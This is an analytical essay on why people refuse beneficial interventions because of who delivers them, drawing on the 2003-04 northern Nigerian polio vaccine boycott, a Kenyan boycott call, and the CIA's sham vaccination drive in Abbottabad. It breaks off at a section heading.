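# When beneficial interventions are refused because of who delivers them

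## What it means to refuse a benefit because of its provider

People sometimes refuse things that would benefit them because they distrust whoever is offering. In 2003, for example, political and religious leaders in northern Nigeria halted polio vaccination, and some of them suspected that Western governments had tampered with the vaccine. Households have refused free cash, governments have refused food aid during food shortages, and towns have voted against fluoride in their water. Aid agencies and health ministries want to know how to prevent such refusals. Whether the people who refuse are making a mistake is a harder question, and the answer varies considerably from case to case.

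A provider is the person, organisation, state or machine that offers or delivers a benefit, together with its visible backers. Backers are included because recipients take them into account. Patients may see a village clinic funded by a foreign government as simply that government's clinic. The messenger, the person who presents the offer, can be someone else, such as a neighbour whom the clinic pays to knock on doors. Provider-based refusal is turning down something that one would have accepted, on the same terms, from another provider. Nobody can tell from a refusal alone whether it was provider-based, because that depends on what the same person would have done if another provider had made the same offer.

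### Refusals that look alike from outside

Officials who count doses or sign-ups measure only uptake, the share of people offered a benefit who accept it. Low uptake has many causes, most of them unrelated to the provider.

Some people object to the intervention itself rather than to whoever delivers it. A mother who thinks polio drops are useless would refuse them even from her own doctor. A systematic review of vaccine research that The Communication Initiative summarises makes this distinction by listing trust in the product separately from trust in the provider.

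Others object to compulsion. Reactance, a term from Jack Brehm's 1966 work in psychology, is the unpleasant state people enter when something threatens a freedom they thought they had, along with the urge to take it back. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) adapts a human test of reactance for language models. The test isolates reactance by giving every subject the same facts about the harm a habit does, then either recommending a change ("consider doing it responsibly") or demanding one ("you have to stop it"). If the demand meets more resistance, the facts cannot explain the difference. A parent who resents a school vaccine mandate may not object to the nurse who gives the vaccine.

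A person may also refuse a benefit because of its terms rather than its provider. Someone who declines a free health app because it collects her location would decline it from any developer that asked for the same data. But the two kinds of refusal can be hard to separate, because the value of a term often depends on who has to keep it. A promise to delete the data after a year is worth less from a firm that has broken such promises before than from one with a clean record. Two offers with the same wording can therefore differ in substance, and an objection that seems to be about the terms may actually be about the provider.

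When people go without a beneficial intervention, it is probably most often because they never hear of the offer, live a day's walk from the clinic, or forget, rather than because they refuse it. Vaccine researchers often sort the causes of hesitancy into confidence, convenience and complacency, and only confidence involves trust.

### What people hold against a provider

The most obvious reason to refuse a benefit because of its provider is fear of hidden harm. People may fear that a vaccine is a sterilisation programme, or that free software collects data for the police. This is a failure of trust in motives, the belief that a provider means well and is not hiding its purpose. Trust in competence is the belief that a provider can do what it says. The sociologist Coleman, whose decision rule is discussed below, used the terms integrity and capability. Zheng and colleagues (2023) draw the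 same distinction in *When Does Competence Matter*, where competence is whether someone can deliver, whatever they intend, and character is whether they intend to deliver what they can.

When people fear a provider's motives, evidence of its competence may do nothing for acceptance, or may reduce it. A woman who believes that a clinic wants to sterilise her is not reassured to hear that its surgeons are excellent, because skill makes a hostile provider more dangerous. Zheng and colleagues describe a long-standing view that competence and good intentions contribute to trust independently and add up. That seems right for a plumber, but it fails when the recipient takes the provider for an enemy.

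People can also refuse an offer they believe is sound. One reason is that they do not want to owe the provider or depend on it. In *Relational Barriers*, Bland and Ross (2008) drew on years of work with the parties to the conflicts in Northern Ireland and in Israel and the Palestinian territories. They observed that weaker parties tend to receive a stronger party's unilateral concessions coolly, even when the concessions would objectively leave them better off, because accepting confirms a position they find humiliating. They were writing about peace talks, so applying the point to aid is an extrapolation. But a gift from someone powerful can put the recipient in much the same position, and a gift that calls for some later, unnamed favour is worse.

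People may also refuse a benefit to avoid complicity with its provider. In *Costly rejection of wrongdoers by infants and children*, Tasimi and Wynn (2016) found traces of this motive very early in life. In one experiment, children aged five and eight met a nice character who offered one sticker and a mean character who offered two, four, eight or sixteen (Medical Xpress, 2016). When the gap was modest, most children took the single sticker, but when the mean character offered sixteen, most accepted them. A child might suspect a trick, but stickers are unlikely to conceal any harm, so the children probably disliked dealing with someone who behaves badly, though a large enough offer could outweigh that dislike.

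Finally, refusal can be protest or bargaining. A village may turn vaccinators away until the government repairs its well. The villagers may believe that the vaccine is safe and effective but still refuse it, because the government wants high coverage and they have little else to bargain with. They would accept the same vaccine from a charity, since turning the charity away would put no pressure on the government. This meets the definition of provider-based refusal, and reassuring the villagers about safety will not end it.

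### When refusing a probable benefit makes sense

For fear of hidden harm there is a simple rule. Let p be the probability, as the recipient sees it, that the offer is what it seems. Let B be the benefit if it is, and H the hidden harm if it is not, both measured against what happens if the person refuses. On average, accepting brings in pB and costs (1 − p)H. A person who cares only about the average outcome should accept if

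pB > (1 − p)H,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > H / (B + H).

Suppose, for illustration, that B = 10 and H = 100, so that the offer is moderately useful if genuine and would be ten times as bad if the suspicion were true. The threshold for p is then 100/110, or about 0.91. Someone who puts p at 0.85 thinks the offer is very probably genuine, but accepting it has an expected value of 8.5 − 15 = −6.5, so she should refuse. Similarly, few people would eat a wild mushroom that was 85 per cent likely to be edible. If a different provider makes the same offer, with B and H unchanged, and she puts p at 0.97, the expected value is 9.7 − 3 = 6.7 and she should accept.

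In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture from the early 1980s, the sociologist James Coleman expressed the same rule as betting odds: place trust if p/(1 − p) is greater than the potential loss divided by the potential gain. His main example was a manager at Hambros, a London merchant bank, who committed £200,000 within minutes on a Norwegian shipowner's word over the telephone. The manager knew exactly how much the bank could lose. He had a vaguer idea of what it could gain in future business, and the chance of repayment was the least certain of the three. Coleman concluded that people in this position look for information that will move p well above or below the threshold. A banker's job depends on having such information, but a parent with a stranger at the door has very little and may be guessing at all three quantities.

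In another of Coleman's examples, a farmer baled hay for a newcomer he had never met because the newcomer's neighbour asked him to. The farmer trusted the neighbour, who knew the newcomer better than he did. In the same way, a good messenger can help people trust an unfamiliar provider. Coleman distinguished this kind of adviser, who risks only his reputation for judgement, from a guarantor, who bears the loss if things go wrong.

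The threshold depends on the size of the possible benefit and harm. If an outbreak raises the vaccine's benefit B from 10 to 100, p need only exceed 0.5. When the doubt is only about competence, the threshold is usually low, because the typical failure is that the intervention does nothing. With harm H at 1 and B at 10, p need only exceed about 0.09. The threshold is high only where incompetence injures people, as a contaminated batch or a dirty needle would.

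People seem to want more assurance than the rule requires when the risk comes from someone else's conduct. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues asked people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States for the lowest probability of a good outcome at which they would give up a sure payoff. Chance decided the outcome in one version and a second player decided it in the other, with the same payoffs and probabilities. People generally required a higher probability when the outcome depended on a person. One way to model this is to add a harm from betrayal, K, to H, so that the threshold becomes (H + K)/(B + H + K). With K = 50, it rises from 0.91 to 0.94. Whether requiring the higher probability is a bias depends on whether betrayal is itself a harm, and many people would say it is.

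Debt, complicity and lost bargaining power need a separate term, because they burden the recipient even when the offer is genuine. If C is their sum, accepting makes sense only if pB − (1 − p)H > C. When C is larger than B, accepting doesn't make sense even if the recipient is certain that the offer is genuine. For most of the children offered stickers, C was evidently greater than the value of a few extra stickers but less than the value of fifteen extra.

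The rule has a serious weakness. It takes p and H from the person's own beliefs, so an alarming enough rumour will justify refusing almost anything. If H is 10,000 and the benefit is 10, p has to exceed 0.999 for the rule to favour accepting, and few strangers could earn that much confidence from anyone. A refusal can therefore follow sensibly from a baseless belief, so warranted distrust needs its own definition. It is distrust that the evidence available to the refuser supports, whether or not the particular offer was harmful.

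### Changing the provider and nothing else

Researchers test whether the provider made the difference by offering the same benefit from two providers, holding everything else equal and comparing acceptance. This can be called a provider comparison. The cleanest early examples come from negotiation research on reactive devaluation, which Bland and Ross describe as a tendency to devalue compromises and concessions once they have been offered, especially by an adversary.

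The best-known figures come from a Cold War study by the psychologists Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross and their colleagues. They described a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear arsenals to passers-by in the United States, varying only who had supposedly written it. When they attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 per cent thought it even-handed or favourable to the United States. The figure was 80 per cent for unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent for the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. With the analysts as a rough neutral baseline, support was 10 points higher for Reagan and 36 points lower for Gorbachev, so most of the gap between the two leaders was a penalty for the adversary.

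*Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies conducted during the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In one, Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace plan lower when the researchers presented it as Palestinian than when they presented it as their own government's. In another, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed the other side had written it. In that same study, Arabs and Jewish hawks thought a proposal from the dovish Israeli government of the time was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. The hawks were discounting an offer from their own state. They seem to have cared about whether the people behind the plan shared their interests, and nationality was only a rough guide to that.

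Groups such as villages and cabinets make many of the most important refusals, and discussion within the group may not weaken the effect. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested reactive devaluation and two other biases in people deciding alone, in groups of equals, and in groups where a leader heard advice and then chose. Neither kind of group discussion significantly reduced the biases, according to *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiments with language models in the human roles.

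Refusing an offer because it comes from an adversary can be reasonable, because the adversary's authorship is evidence about the offer. A rival government drafts a plan to suit itself, knows things about its own intentions that nobody else knows, and will carry out half of the terms. When the value of a proposal is uncertain, an opponent's approval is a fair reason to look for hidden drawbacks. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* found people drawing this sort of inference with authorship held fixed. Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession that Israel had proposed, and their rating of it depended on whether the Palestinians accepted or rejected it in the report.

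The participants in the authorship experiments were also given a false label. The researchers knew the plan was Israeli, but participants had no way to know that the label "Palestinian" was uninformative. Marking the plan down was a mistake about that plan, but it could still have been a reasonable response to the information they had. Maoz and colleagues' third study examined whether people interpret the terms themselves differently depending on the author. If they do, people who read the same text under different labels are in effect judging different proposals. Peace plans contain many clauses that can be read in more than one way. Cash already in hand leaves much less room for interpretation, so an equally large discount on it would be harder to defend.

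The defence is also weaker when what people dislike about a source has little to do with the offer. *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) reports that an economic recommendation persuades less when the speaker has also voiced a moral view that the listener rejects. In the paper's model, this happens because hearing both from one speaker makes the recommended action seem typical of the other camp. That association should be much weaker when someone else voices the moral view. An adviser's values do sometimes shape the advice, but that is a weaker reason to reject it than an enemy's signature is to reject a treaty.

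So provider comparisons can establish that the provider changed the decision. They cannot by themselves establish that it should not have.

### Three questions to ask of any refusal

An intervention counts as a benefit only if it would have benefited the people who refused it, on the terms they actually faced. The provider's confidence in it is not enough. Evidence that emerges after the refusal also counts. If a later trial finds that a programme had no effect, the people who turned it down lost nothing, whatever their reasons were.

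People refuse a benefit because of its provider if they would have accepted it from someone else. The best way to test this is to randomise who makes the offer. Failing that, it helps if the provider changed while the offer stayed the same, though other things tend to change at the same time. Surveys of trust are weaker evidence than they look. *Mistrust and Missed Shots* linked the answers that more than 22,000 New Zealanders gave about trust between 2014 and 2018 to their later COVID-19 vaccinations. People with more trust, especially in the police and in other people generally, tended to get vaccinated sooner. The researchers measured trust before the pandemic, so people could not have been justifying a vaccine decision when they answered. But the study did not vary who offered the vaccine, and people who trust the police could easily have other habits that make them quicker to get vaccinated,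 whoever offers it.

Whether the distrust was warranted depends on what the refusers had seen, heard or lived through by the time they refused, including how this provider, or others like it, had treated people like them. Facts that emerged later don't count. Even when a vaccine is safe, distrust of the people bringing it can be warranted if they have deceived the same community before. A provider that has earned trust on every count may still lack legitimacy, which is the right to deliver the benefit or to decide on it.

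## The polio vaccine boycott in northern Nigeria, 2003 to 2004

Polio is a virus that mostly infects young children and can paralyse them for life. Since 1988 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative has tried to eliminate it by giving oral vaccine drops to every child under five, often at home. The initiative is a partnership of the World Health Organization (WHO), UNICEF, Rotary International, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and national governments. Its largest donor in 2003 was the United States. In northern Nigeria, the campaign was therefore visibly backed by both the West and the federal government, and many people in the mainly Muslim region distrusted both.

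### From a doctor's warning to a state ban

On 21 July 2003, Jama'atu Nasril Islam, an umbrella body for northern Muslim groups, held a meeting. An emir, one of the region's traditional rulers, submitted a memo about his people's fear that the polio campaign was a scheme to shrink Muslim populations. According to a northern newspaper quoted in *Diplomacy And The Polio Immunization Boycott In Northern Nigeria* (Kaufmann and Feldbaum, 2009), some senior emirs tried to dismiss the memo, but Datti Ahmed, a respected Kano physician who led the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, told reporters that his council had reason to suspect HIV and anti-fertility substances in the vaccine. He wanted vaccination to stop until someone had investigated.

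Kano State suspended the polio vaccination campaign in August 2003. It could do this because Nigeria's federal government sets health policy, but the states run primary care, including immunisation (Jegede, 2007, *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?*).

Accounts differ on how many states took part. Jegede names three: Kano, Zamfara and Kaduna. Ghinai, Willott and colleagues (2013), in *Listening to the rumours*, count five, adding Bauchi and Niger. The counts differ because the participating states changed around an emergency vaccination round in late February 2004. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Two more Nigerian states boycott polio campaign* (2004), Kaduna relented just in time for the round, and Niger and Bauchi withdrew from it a day after it began. So three states were boycotting before the round, four during it, and five at one time or another.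 Kano held out for almost a year. Bauchi, Niger and Zamfara each missed only one round, according to Yahya's *Polio Vaccines* (2006), which draws on fieldwork in the region.

The federal government tried to settle the matter with laboratory tests. It set up a technical committee in October 2003, but the Supreme Council rejected the committee's report on the grounds that Muslims had too little say in it. The government then appointed a new committee with members from Jama'atu Nasril Islam. The council rejected that one too, because it wanted its own nominees. Ahmed also objected to testing by "interested parties like UNICEF", which had brought the vaccine into the country.

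Early in 2004 Haruna Kaita, a northern scientist and dean of pharmaceutical sciences at Ahmadu Bello University, announced that the vaccine contained traces of oestrogen and warned that oestrogen can cause infertility. He had chaired a team that tested the vaccine in India. According to Ghinai and colleagues, the eradication initiative replied that the water used in the tests probably contained impurities, and that the amount he reported would have no effect on health anyway. Kaita called this absurd. In 2011 he told Ghinai and colleagues that the polio authorities had "mismanaged a simple issue" by refusing to engage with northern scientists on the science.

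Meanwhile a federal delegation that included Muslim leaders had gone to South Africa, India and Indonesia to watch further tests. The government at first held back the results without explanation, which increased suspicion. When the results came out in March, the delegation declared the vaccine safe, but it too had found oestrogen. *Shekarau snubs vaccine advice* (2004), a post on the blog Bartholomew's Notes, quotes the delegation's findings that some samples contained traces of oestradiol, a form of oestrogen, and that no progesterone was found. The oestradiol levels were below those in recycled drinking water in several developed countries, and the equipment could detect one part in a hundred billion.

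By then the real disagreement was about dose. Two drops of vaccine weigh about a tenth of a gram, so at the detection limit they would contain about a trillionth of a gram of hormone. A typical contraceptive pill contains more than ten million times as much oestrogen. Even if the samples had contained a thousand times that limit, the pill would contain over ten thousand times more. This comparison was a much better answer to Kaita than blaming the water, which implied that his team had botched the test.

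In March the Sultan of Sokoto, the north's highest-ranking Muslim traditional leader, publicly accepted that the vaccine was safe. By April the governor of Kano, Ibrahim Shekarau, was the only government official still opposing vaccination. He agreed to accept vaccine from Indonesia, announced in July that local tests had cleared it, and relaunched the campaign on 31 July by giving the drops to his infant daughter. The Supreme Council remained opposed.

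### What the boycott cost

Nigeria had 202 polio cases in 2002 and 1,143 in 2006, according to Ghinai and colleagues, and responding to the outbreaks cost the eradication initiative more than $500 million. Kaufmann and Feldbaum write that the disease spread into twenty countries across Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia.

A year without polio campaigns in a large and badly protected state very probably made the epidemic bigger and helped to export it, but the boycott did not cause the whole rise from 202 cases to 1,143. Yahya points out that reported cases in Nigeria were already climbing, from under 50 in 2000 to over 350 in 2003, and that immunisation had been declining since about 1990. In the north-west, which includes Kano, only about 4 per cent of children had received all their routine vaccines. The 1,143 cases also came two years after Kano resumed polio campaigns.

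Shekarau defended the ban in February 2004 as the lesser of two evils. He said it was better to sacrifice two, three or even ten children to polio than to let hundreds of thousands of girls, possibly millions, become infertile. His argument follows the threshold rule from the previous section. If the vaccine saves 10 children when it is genuine and harms 100,000 when it is not, and each child counts equally, accepting it makes sense only if the probability that it is genuine exceeds 100,000/100,010, or about 0.9999. On these numbers, a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the vaccine is not genuine would be enough to justify the ban.

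Later case counts showed that his figure for polio was far too low, but correcting it would not have settled the argument. With 1,000 children at risk from polio and 100,000 from the rumoured sterilisation, the threshold is still about 0.99, so the decision depended almost entirely on whether it was reasonable to give the rumour even a 1 per cent chance of being true. Ibrahim Gambari, a UN envoy whose father was a northern emir, told both Shekarau and Ahmed, "Suppose you are wrong," and asked them to consider the children they would be condemning.

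### Why people in Kano were ready to believe it

The most specific grievance was over a drug trial. In 1996 Nigeria had a meningitis epidemic with 109,580 recorded cases and 11,717 deaths. Pfizer, the American drug company, sent a team to Kano to test a new antibiotic, trovafloxacin (Trovan), which it had not yet tested in children. The team gave Trovan to 100 children and ceftriaxone, a standard treatment, to another 100. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group.

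Those numbers do not suggest that Trovan was deadlier than ceftriaxone. The overall death rate in the trial, 5.5 per cent, was also lower than the epidemic's 10.7 per cent, though this comparison is weak because the children in the trial were under close medical care. The more serious charges concerned how Pfizer ran the trial. Parents said nobody had told them the drug was experimental, and that they thought their children were getting the standard medicine Doctors Without Borders was giving out next door. Archibong and Annan (2021), in *We are not guinea pigs*, also report an allegation that the children on ceftriaxone got about a third of the recommended dose on most days. If this is true, the comparison between the two drugs is much less reliable, because underdosing could have raised the number of deaths on ceftriaxone.

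The Washington Post broke the story in December 2000, and thirty Nigerian families sued Pfizer in New York in 2001. An American judge ruled in 2005 that the case belonged in Nigeria. In 2006 the Post obtained a secret report in which a Nigerian government panel called the trial illegal. Pfizer denied wrongdoing throughout, and in 2009 it settled with Kano state for a reported $75 million. Sources disagree about Pfizer's responsibility for the deaths. Archibong and Annan write that the panel found Pfizer at fault, while *Controversial Ebola vaccine trials in Ghana* (Kummervold, Schulz and colleagues, 2017) says that the deaths were deemed unrelated to the drug and that the settlement concerned ethical misconduct.

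Parents in 2003 did not know about the leaked report or the settlement, but they knew about the newspaper investigation, the lawsuit and the families' accounts, and court proceedings that April had put the story back in the news. Pfizer did not make the polio vaccine, so its conduct was not direct evidence about the drops. But Ahmed argued that the federal health ministry and UN agencies had approved the trial, and the ministry was also behind the polio campaign. Its failure to protect Kano's children during the trial gave parents a reason to doubt its assurances about the vaccine.

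The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq suggested a motive for the supposed plot. The invasion of Iraq began in March 2003, and a WHO doctor working in Kano said that people there saw America as fighting Muslims. This helps explain the timing of the boycott but not why it happened in Kano, since Muslims all over the world saw the same wars. All but five of the 57 member states of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference were already free of polio, with help from the same eradication initiative.

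Nigeria's domestic politics better explains why the boycott happened where it did. In April 2003 Olusegun Obasanjo, a southern Christian, won re-election as president against Muhammadu Buhari, a northern Muslim. That same month Shekarau won the governorship of Kano for Buhari's party with the Supreme Council's backing, so he had reason both to listen to Ahmed and to make trouble for the president. Some officials thought he was bargaining, and one from WHO told Ghinai and colleagues that the vaccinations had become "a pawn" in a strategy to get more federal money. But John Campbell, the American ambassador at the time, said that popular fear came first and that northern leaders gave in to it "with some reluctance". Both accounts may be right, since fear could have started the boycott and political advantage could have kept it going.

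An earlier population policy made the sterilisation rumour easier to believe. In the 1980s the federal government adopted a policy of limiting women to four children, and some Nigerians suspected that immunisation was another way of enforcing it. Jegede notes that people in the south had the same suspicion, so this history explains why the rumour was about sterilisation, but not why only northern states boycotted the vaccine.

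The offer itself also made people suspicious. Vaccinators kept coming to their doors with free polio drops, while local clinics lacked basic medicines and children were dying of malaria and measles. A journalist whom Jegede quotes compared it to a stranger going door to door in America handing out $100 bills. People reasonably questioned the campaign's motives, since a provider that cared about their children would presumably have started with the diseases that killed the most children. The focus on polio had an innocent explanation, which is that eradication only works if vaccinators reach nearly every child everywhere, and donors fund it as a global project. But that also means the campaign's priorities did differ from Kano's.

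The Pfizer trial had taken place in Kano, and the state also had a new governor with a grudge against the president. Because Kano was the only state to continue the boycott for long, nobody can say how much each factor contributed to it.

### Measuring the effect of the Pfizer story

Archibong and Annan tried to isolate the effect of the Pfizer disclosure statistically. They used four rounds of Nigerian household surveys covering children born between 1985 and 2013, and compared how vaccination changed among the children of Muslim and non-Muslim mothers after the Post's investigation. They focused on Muslim mothers because the children in the trial were Muslim and Muslim leaders had led the protests that followed. Stripped down, their model is

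vaccinated = γ (born after 2000 × Muslim mother) + β (Muslim mother) + controls.

Here β is the gap between the two groups before the disclosure, and γ is how much that gap changed afterwards. The controls include the mother's age and education, her district, the child's year of birth, and anything that affected a whole state in a given year. Archibong and Annan left out children born between 1996 and 2000, because rumours of the trial could already have reached their parents.

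The table gives their estimates of γ in percentage points. None of the figures in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Vaccine | All mothers | Mothers with some schooling | Districts up to half Muslim | Mostly Muslim districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | −9.1 | −7.3 | −7.0 | −5.9 |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough, tetanus | −8.9 | −8.7 | −9.9 | −2.5 |
| Polio | −5.1 | −6.7 | −6.3 | −1.3 |
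| Measles | −8.6 | −9.1 | −9.8 | −4.2 |

The 5.1-point fall in polio vaccination was about 11 per cent of the earlier rate among Muslim mothers' children. Archibong and Annan found a clear effect only among mothers who had been to school, which they attribute to these mothers being more likely to have read the news. A Muslim elder in Kano similarly told Yahya that education was why people asked what was in the medicine. The schooling result fits poorly with the common view that ignorance drove the refusals, including Ghinai and colleagues' suggestion that poorly educated parents could not judge whether the rumours were credible.

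The study provides little evidence about Kano itself, however. About 99 per cent of Kano's residents are Muslim, so there are hardly any non-Muslim mothers to compare with, and the controls remove any fall in vaccination common to the whole state. The estimates for mostly Muslim districts are also imprecise. For polio, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 7. Archibong and Annan treat the effect there as essentially zero, but calling it unknown would be safer.

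The surveys also have no data on children born from 1991 to 1997, so the "before" group consists of children born up to 1990, and the differences between Muslim and non-Muslim families could have changed a lot in the following decade. The timing of the decline supports the Pfizer explanation. Vaccination of Muslim mothers' children dropped sharply just after the disclosure and was lowest in 2001 for most vaccines and 2002 for polio, before the boycott and the Iraq war, though the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Afghanistan fall in the same period. The study is good evidence that one company's misconduct made some parents refuse vaccines that the company had nothing to do with, but how much that misconduct contributed to the boycott is still a matter of judgement.

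### The same vaccine from Indonesia

Kano's return to vaccination is the closest this case comes to a comparison of providers. The state had refused oral polio vaccine from UNICEF and the federal government, then accepted it from Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country. But Yahya reports that the Indonesian manufacturer, Biopharma, already supplied the eradication initiative, and Kaufmann and Feldbaum add that Nigeria had been using Indonesian vaccine for years before the boycott. UNICEF quietly diverted some of its shipments. Officials in Kano were thus accepting much the same product, presented as coming from a different source.

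The vaccine's origin changed, but Kano also got to check the vaccine itself. On 26 April, Kano's deputy governor said that a state delegation would go to Indonesia with federal officials, and that Kano would allow the vaccine in if the delegation was satisfied, according to a cable in the U.S. Embassy in Abuja's *Nigeria* (2004) series of reports. At the relaunch, Shekarau credited a committee "from our own people", according to Al Jazeera's *Nigerians restart polio immunisation*. The federal delegation had reached the same conclusion in March, but Kano had not accepted it. Since the source of the vaccine and the people vouching for it changed together, it is impossible to tell which mattered more.

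Pressure on the governor was also rising. The Organisation of the Islamic Conference had urged its members to speed up eradication, and senior Muslim scholars abroad had issued rulings in favour of the vaccine. WHO could show that Kano was the source of 80 per cent of the world's polio paralysis. Officials also warned Shekarau that travellers from Kano might need vaccination before making the pilgrimage to Mecca. Some of the people Kaufmann and Feldbaum interviewed suspected a private deal with the federal government, while others thought a deal could not have stayed secret. The embassy's cable shows that Kano had agreed to the Indonesian plan two months before WHO publicly announced on 30 June that it was considering further measures against international spread. The religious endorsements came earlier, so they are harder to rule out as a cause of the agreement.

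Kaufmann and Feldbaum call the Indonesian vaccine a face-saving way to withdraw from the boycott. On that reading, the new provider may not have changed Shekarau's beliefs about the drops, but it let him say that he had protected his people from a bad vaccine and found them a good one.

Parents had no part in that bargain, and it did not persuade many of them. The first drive reached 58 per cent of Kano's children, according to UNICEF figures in VOA's *Polio Vaccinations Resume in Nigerian State* (2004). UNICEF's spokesman blamed short notice and said that vaccinators had met only small pockets of refusal. Vaccinators interviewed for the Mail & Guardian's *Nigerian parents still refusing polio vaccine* (2004) described more resistance. One visited sixteen houses on his first day, and every family turned him away. Another heard parents use the phrase "American agent", even though the vaccine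 now came from Indonesia. The few parents who accepted told this vaccinator that they had never believed the rumours. These few interviews can't show how common refusal was, but UNICEF was running the campaign and had good reason to sound encouraging.

Yahya's interviews a year later suggest that some families cared more about who gave the vaccine than about which country made it. A woman in a village in Kano said that her husband would not let the door-to-door vaccinators touch their son, but allowed her to get him the polio vaccine at the antenatal clinic. She trusted a health worker who had been there for years and "would not give something that would hurt my baby". This is only one family's account, but it fits the definition of provider-based refusal more closely than the governor's decision does, because the same parents refused the vaccine from strangers and accepted it from someone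 they knew.

### A similar call in Kenya

In 2015 Kenya's Catholic bishops called for a boycott of a polio campaign on much the same grounds. The year before, they had complained that a tetanus vaccine for women contained a contraceptive hormone. They wanted to test the polio vaccine before the campaign began, and the government postponed the campaign to consult them. The bishops called for the boycott after the two sides could not agree on how to test the vaccine.

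Very few parents refused the vaccine. Njeru, Ajack and colleagues (2016), in *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio vaccination coverage?*, surveyed 90,157 children after the August campaign and found that vaccinators had reached 93 per cent, compared with 94 per cent in the previous campaign. Among the children they missed, the share whose parents had refused rose from 6 to 12 per cent. Refusals therefore rose from roughly 0.3 to 0.8 per cent of all children, in a country where 23 per cent of people are Catholic. Coverage fell in some counties and rose in others, and these changes were unrelated to the share of Catholics in each county.

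Njeru and colleagues attribute the contrast to Nigeria's history: the Pfizer trial, the population policy, the low use of modern health care in the north and the dispute over the election. These probably all mattered, but they do not discuss a simpler difference, which is who had the power to stop the campaign. Kenya's bishops could only ask parents to refuse, and the government sent vaccinators anyway. In Kano the state government stopped the campaign, so even parents who wanted the drops could not get them at their door. Comparing a year-long shutdown with a one-point dip therefore overstates how much more Kano's parents distrusted the vaccine. Kano's 58 per cent in August 2004 is a fairer comparison with Kenya's 93 per cent, though it followed a year of official warnings. Parents in the Kenyan survey were not asked why they ignored the bishops.

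### What the fears got right

The drops did not contain HIV or enough hormone to affect anyone's fertility. They did carry a risk, though, because oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that very occasionally paralyses a child who receives it. The virus can also pass from child to child and mutate until it causes outbreaks, known as vaccine-derived polio. Many countries without polio had already switched to a costlier vaccine made from killed virus. The Emir of Dutse publicly asked why Nigerian children should take a vaccine that was not good enough for American ones.

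It was fair to ask about the oral polio vaccine's risks, and there was a reasonable answer. The vaccine is cheap and easy to give, and where wild polio is common it prevents far more paralysis than it causes. Its own small risk matters more once wild polio is gone. But a campaign that says only that the vaccine is safe leaves people to learn about that risk from its opponents. A boycott also increases the danger, because vaccine-derived strains spread where too few children are immune.

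The vaccine benefited the children of Kano, but their leaders' distrust in July 2003 had some basis. A foreign company had apparently experimented on local children without proper consent, federal regulators had failed to stop it, and the people asking for trust had not visibly put things right. This history justified demanding independent tests, but it was not good evidence of a worldwide plot to sterilise Muslims with a vaccine that Muslim countries had used to eliminate polio. Globalnyt's *Nigeria* reports that Yusuf Bala Usman, who lectured at Kaita's university and whose daughter had polio, suggested the obvious check of whether Nigerians vaccinated since 1964 had trouble having children. After the March results, the ban was much harder to justify than it had been at the start.

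Nigeria was declared free of wild polio in 2020, making it one of the last countries to eliminate the virus. Since then, the polio paralysing Nigerian children has been vaccine-derived. This kind also persists in neighbouring Niger and Chad, which reported 3 and 55 cases in 2023, according to *Implications of conflict on vaccination in the Sahel region* (Sabahelzain, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025). Kano still has groups of children who have had no routine vaccines. People interviewed there for *Zero dose children in Kano State Nigeria* (2026) gave reasons including poverty, fear of side effects and distrust of free services.

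## The CIA's sham vaccination drive in Pakistan

In Nigeria people suspected a plot that did not exist. The Pakistani Taliban, an Islamist movement at war with the Pakistani state, also spread rumours about vaccinators, including that they spied for the West. In 2011 one team in Pakistan really was working for American intelligence, although its health workers did not know it.

### What happened in Abbottabad

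In the summer of 2010, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) learned that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, might be living in a compound in Abbottabad. It wanted proof before American forces entered Pakistan, an important partner. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) reports that the CIA planned to collect DNA from children in the compound and compare it with DNA from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston.

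The agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi. A Pakistani government commission later put his payment at 10 million rupees, or about $100,000 (Bergen, 2013). Afridi hired junior health workers without telling them the drive's purpose, and Pakistan's health authorities knew nothing about it. In March 2011 the team began vaccinating children against hepatitis B in a poor part of the city. A few weeks later it moved to Bilal Town, the rich suburb where the compound stood. An American official said that Afridi got into the compound but did not get the family's DNA (Schone, 2011, *CIA Ran Fake Vaccine Program to Target Osama Bin Laden*). American forces killed bin Laden there in early May.

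As far as Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann know, the vaccine was safe. But protection against hepatitis B normally takes three doses over several months. If the team never went back to the first neighbourhood, the children there got fewer doses than a real campaign would have given them.

The Guardian revealed the operation on 11 July 2011. Brumfiel reported in Nature that public health researchers in the region warned almost at once that the rumour alone could set back vaccination. The US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, confirmed Afridi's role in January 2012, and a Pakistani court later sentenced the doctor to 33 years in prison.

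The Taliban had been campaigning against vaccines for years. One of its leaders, Maulana Fazlullah, told his radio audience that the polio campaign was a Jewish and Christian plot to make Muslims impotent. Other Islamists said vaccines contained pig fat. After the Guardian's report, the Taliban pushed the spying accusation much harder, and a religious edict in June 2012 warned that "polio agents could also be spies", citing Afridi. The CIA's operation supported only the spying accusation, not the claims about pig fat or impotence, but parents who had dismissed everything the Taliban said about vaccines now knew it had been right about something.

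### Comparing children born before and after the disclosure

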